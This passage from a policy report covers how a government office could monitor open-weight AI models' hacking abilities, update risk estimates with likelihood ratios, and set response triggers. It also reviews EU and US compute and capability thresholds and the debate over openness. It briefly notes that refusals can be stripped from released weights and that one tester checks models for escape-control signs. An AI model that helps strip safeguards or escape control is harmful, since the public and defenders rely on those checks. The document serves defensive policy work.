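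Parts of NTIA's 2024 assessment are now out of date. NTIA found the marginal risk in hacking unclear, partly because attack tools such as Metasploit were already free, and expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and similar deception. Since then, GLM-5.3 has turned public code changes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. NTIA also found that no model of the time gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That finding is harder to reassess because there are few good tests of open-weight models in biology.

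### What to watch, and who reports it

A small office could run the following routine with a few technical staff and a budget for testing. The intervals are suggestions.

| Signal | How often to check | Where to look now | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New closed capabilities | At every major release | Developers' safety reports, AISI, Epoch AI | Scores, and the earliest date anyone had access |
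| Technical reports | Weekly | Developers' papers and code | New methods and the evidence for each claimed gain |
| Weight releases | Daily | Hugging Face | Download date, size, licence and base model |
| Independent tests | As they appear | AISI, Epoch AI, Concordia AI | Scores, token limits and who ran the test |
| Compute access | Monthly | Export rules, company filings, press reports | Chips that each leading developer can use |
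| Running cost | Monthly | Price lists and the office's own runs | Cost per completed task |

The office should review its risk estimates every month and after any major release. With a four-month lag, a quarterly review could let three of those months pass before anyone considered a new closed model.

Independent test results are usually published after a model's weights. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished testing it on 8 July and published a summary on 17 July, a month after the release. CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after the model's release. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out before the weights were due, so evaluators can publish sooner when a developer offers the model online before releasing its weights.

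CAISI may no longer be a dependable source. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre that has been renamed CAISSI, has no permanent leader and has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. By November it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. In either case, an office outside the US government can't base its plans on the centre's results, because it may never see them.

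AISI and Epoch AI can fill much of the gap in hacking, and Epoch AI's index covers general ability. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, runs a public risk monitor that tests Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for signs that a model could escape control. Its results are a useful check on Western testers' scores for Chinese models.

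Compute and cost need their own records because they can rise or fall unexpectedly. Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* reports that Z.ai has installed at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips, which American export rules can't easily restrict, in a data centre. It also reports that DeepSeek announced price increases of up to fourfold for its V4 models in August. Such increases affect customers of DeepSeek's own service, but someone running the downloaded weights pays only for hardware and electricity, so the office should estimate the cost of both options.

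Adoption figures are also worth collecting, mainly as evidence of benefits and dependence. CAISI found that a month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, showing that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the tokens sent from the US in August 2026. These figures don't count anyone who runs a model privately, as a careful attacker would. An unpopular model can still be dangerous because an attacker needs only one copy.

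### Updating a probability

Suppose the office thinks there is a 30% chance that an open-weight model will pass some danger threshold within six months. A developer then publishes a technical report showing a large jump in exploit writing from post-training alone. The office judges that it would be three times as likely to see such a report if a model is going to pass the threshold as if none is. (These numbers are invented, as are the rest in this example.)

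The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

1. Convert 30% to odds: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
2. Multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is 3 here: 1.29.
3. Convert back to a probability: 1.29 / (1 + 1.29) = 56%.

The same calculation works with counts of cases. Suppose a model goes on to pass the threshold in 30 of 100 situations like this one. If the evidence appears in 60% of those 30 cases and 20% of the other 70, it appears in 18 cases that lead to a pass and 14 that don't. So 18 of the 32 cases with the evidence, or 56%, lead to a pass.

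Missing evidence also counts, and offices that update only on alarming news will come to overestimate the risk. On the same assumptions, the report would be absent in 40% of the cases that lead to a pass and 80% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the office expected a report by now and none has appeared, the probability should fall from 30% to 18%.

The likelihood ratio is the weakest part of the calculation. With a ratio of 2 the answer would be 46%, and with 5 it would be 68%. The office can base the ratio on how often similar evidence has preceded a pass, but there are few past cases, so it should calculate the result for a range of ratios. Writing the ratio down before seeing the evidence makes it harder to choose one that gives the desired answer.

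### Counting the same evidence twice

Now suppose the model also does well on a second hacking benchmark, and that this result by itself would also have a ratio of 3. Multiplying by 3 again gives odds of 3.86, or a probability of 79%. A third such result would raise it to 92%.

This is correct only if the benchmarks are independent once we know whether a model will pass the threshold, and two tests of similar skills are not. We therefore have to calculate the second ratio among models with the same first result. Suppose that, among models that did well on the first test, 90% of those that will pass the threshold also do well on the second, compared with 75% of those that won't. The second result then multiplies the odds by only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, and the probability rises from 56% to 61%.

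When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4%, and solved 105 ExploitGym tasks within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. These results should count as little more than one piece of evidence, because Z.ai supplied both and both benchmarks test whether a model can build exploits for flaws that the testers supply. An outside group's test of whether the model can carry out a long network attack would add much more, because it would cover a different skill and wouldn't share Z.ai's test set-up.

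Related benchmarks can also disagree in informative ways. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5. But according to Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026), CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description. GLM-5.3 was still behind Fable 5 at building finished attacks. The office should group its evidence by skill and by tester, and give each group one ratio.

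### Triggers and the preparation window

A trigger is a result that the office has agreed in advance to respond to in a particular way. NTIA's *Recommendations* describes the basic arrangement, in which the government keeps, for each risk, one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a list of possible responses. NTIA calls the time between a capability's arrival in closed models and its arrival in open ones the "policymaking runway". AISI describes the same interval as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

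The probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile depends on what it costs. If a patching programme for hospitals costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm should the model arrive, it is worth starting at any probability above 20%. At 30% the office should already have started, and the update to 56% changes nothing. A measure that costs $70 million and prevents the same harm needs a probability above 70%. Here the double counting matters, because 79% would justify the measure and 61% would not. (These costs are invented too, and a real office would also weigh the benefits that a restriction takes away.)

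Cheap, reversible steps can therefore start early, while restrictions need much stronger evidence. For hacking, the triggers might look like this:

| Trigger (illustrative) | Response |
|---|---|
| A closed model completes a long simulated attack in any of ten attempts | Start the clock, give key defenders access to the model and test the best open-weight models |
| The chance of an open-weight equivalent within six months passes 20% | Fund urgent patching and staff for hospitals, utilities and local government |
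| A developer announces an open-weight model near the threshold but hasn't published the weights | Ask for early access and a delay, and send maintainers the flaws that the model finds |
| The weights are public | Assume attackers have them, warn likely targets and ask hosting companies to watch for misuse |

The office must also decide how often a model must succeed at an attack for the result to count. Counting any success is better for attacks that people can easily retry, though it will cause more false alarms. Kimi K3 would have met this standard because it completed a full network attack in one of ten attempts.

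The time available to act can be short. GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, became downloadable on 28 August 2026, 143 days after Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview with outsiders. If a government had taken 30 days to test Mythos Preview and another 30 to agree on a response, and hospitals had then needed 90 days to install fixes, they would have finished a week after GLM-5.3's release. If the government had waited for that release before starting, the hospitals would have been exposed for months.

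Z.ai's two-week safety delay lengthened that window a little. When the company announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, Business Standard reported that it planned to publish the weights within two weeks, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) confirms that it did. The licence also requires some large hosting companies to undergo a safety review by Z.ai.

The delay is a good precedent for the third trigger in the table, because a developer found an unexpected capability and held back the weights. But it offers limited protection, since anyone with the weights can remove the added refusals, and criminals won't apply for a licence review. Z.ai also says that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, more than a thousand of them of medium or high severity. Fixing flaws like these before release protects people even from a modified copy, so a delay is most useful when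 maintainers use it to patch their software.

Each trigger also needs a named official with the authority to act on it. In August 2026, the White House still had no single department or official in charge of AI regulation, and three officials were leading the work jointly, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

### What the law uses as a threshold

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to advise on open weights, and NTIA responded with a report. After a consultation that drew 332 comments, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring risks without restricting the models then available. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. NTIA admitted that the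 government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Until it stopped publishing, CAISI still measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, which is much of what the first two steps require. No official document seems to have set public thresholds like those NTIA proposed.

**The European Union** uses training compute. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a model is classified as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. The provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

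Algorithmic progress makes a limit like this less effective over time, because models trained with less compute than the limit become more capable. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which matched GPT-5 with roughly a seventh of the compute, may already fall just under the limit. The Act took effect in August 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen 3x a year since then, a model trained with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP could now match one that took 10^25 at the time. If it has fallen 10x a year, about 5 × 10^22 FLOP could be enough.

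Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. A copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu from September 2026 still listed the threshold as 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. That power is probably more useful than a new threshold for dealing with an efficient open-weight model.

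It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the compute threshold. Lowering it every year would keep covering a fixed level of danger but bring in more and more small developers. The Commission would have to raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models, because leading developers keep using more compute. The phrase "state of the art" could support either approach.

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which includes compute used for later fine-tuning. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. Changing them would still require new legislation, whereas the European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act.

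In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House chose capability instead. The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order bars using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

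Unlike a FLOP threshold, a capability threshold doesn't go out of date when training becomes cheaper. However, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials wouldn't disclose the finished framework's contents or say who had seen it, so outsiders can't check where its capability threshold is set.

### The gap for open-weight models

The order itself does not exempt open-weight models. The exemption comes from the unpublished framework, and the evidence for it is press reporting. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites people familiar with a closed meeting on 4 August, where officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face the tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an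 exemption, as does 高, who adds that it applies for now. All three accounts concern the same meeting, so they are not independent confirmations, but it would be surprising if all of them were wrong.

The exemption is less damaging than it sounds in one respect, because the government can test weights without anyone's permission once they are public. But the government gives up review before release, the only time when a delay or a decision not to publish can still work. In practice, the US now examines open-weight models, which it can't restrict after release, less closely than models it could still restrict.

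Officials have some reasons for this. Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand unreleased models to the National Security Agency, so the programme would mostly delay American open-weight models and could push users towards Chinese ones. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the administration wants to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. But a voluntary programme could invite American open-weight developers to take part and let them decline.

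The administration has considered other ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes a plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. That might reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but it would not affect criminals' use of the models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Access to chips is the obvious candidate because it affects what a developer can train.

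### The dispute over open weights

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, their 12 recommendations include banning these models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a national programme to build American open-weight models. The programme would include public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

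The chairs have good evidence that companies depend on these models. For example, the coding company Cursor built its own model on Kimi K2.5 and told the committees that it would explore moving away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Their evidence of security risk is weaker. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because the warning that ordinary tests may miss a hidden problem applies to any AI system. He points out that DoorDash already treats the model's outputs as untrusted and checks its files for tampering. He strongly supports the plan for American models.

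The chairs' proposals mostly address dependence, which is a different risk from misuse. A federal ban on Chinese models could protect government networks from a hidden flaw, but it wouldn't stop a ransomware gang from downloading the models. A successful American programme would give the gang another capable model to choose from. The same triggers should therefore apply to open-weight models from any country.

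Defenders of openness think restrictions would sacrifice too many benefits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access and argued that companies in every sector benefit from lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, defends openness on security grounds. His company used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on its own systems, and he says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

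SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated and says that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. In issue 465 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark raises the broader problem that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies can control how people use their models, and open weights remove that control. He also expects large benefits, including a boom in new businesses.

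Delangue and Papadatos are probably each right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled staff and its own servers, and Mozilla could fix a Firefox flaw for everyone with one update. But a hospital may run old equipment that nobody can patch quickly. Delangue's argument is even weaker for biology, where defences take far longer to build.

A monitoring office could gather evidence on this by recording, for each serious flaw that a new closed model finds, how many days hospitals, utilities and small businesses take to install the fix. It could then compare that time with the lag between closed and open-weight models in hacking ability. If most of these organizations install the fix before an open-weight model can exploit the flaw, the case for restricting weights on those grounds is weak. Otherwise, the government needs to speed up patching or find a way to delay the release of weights.
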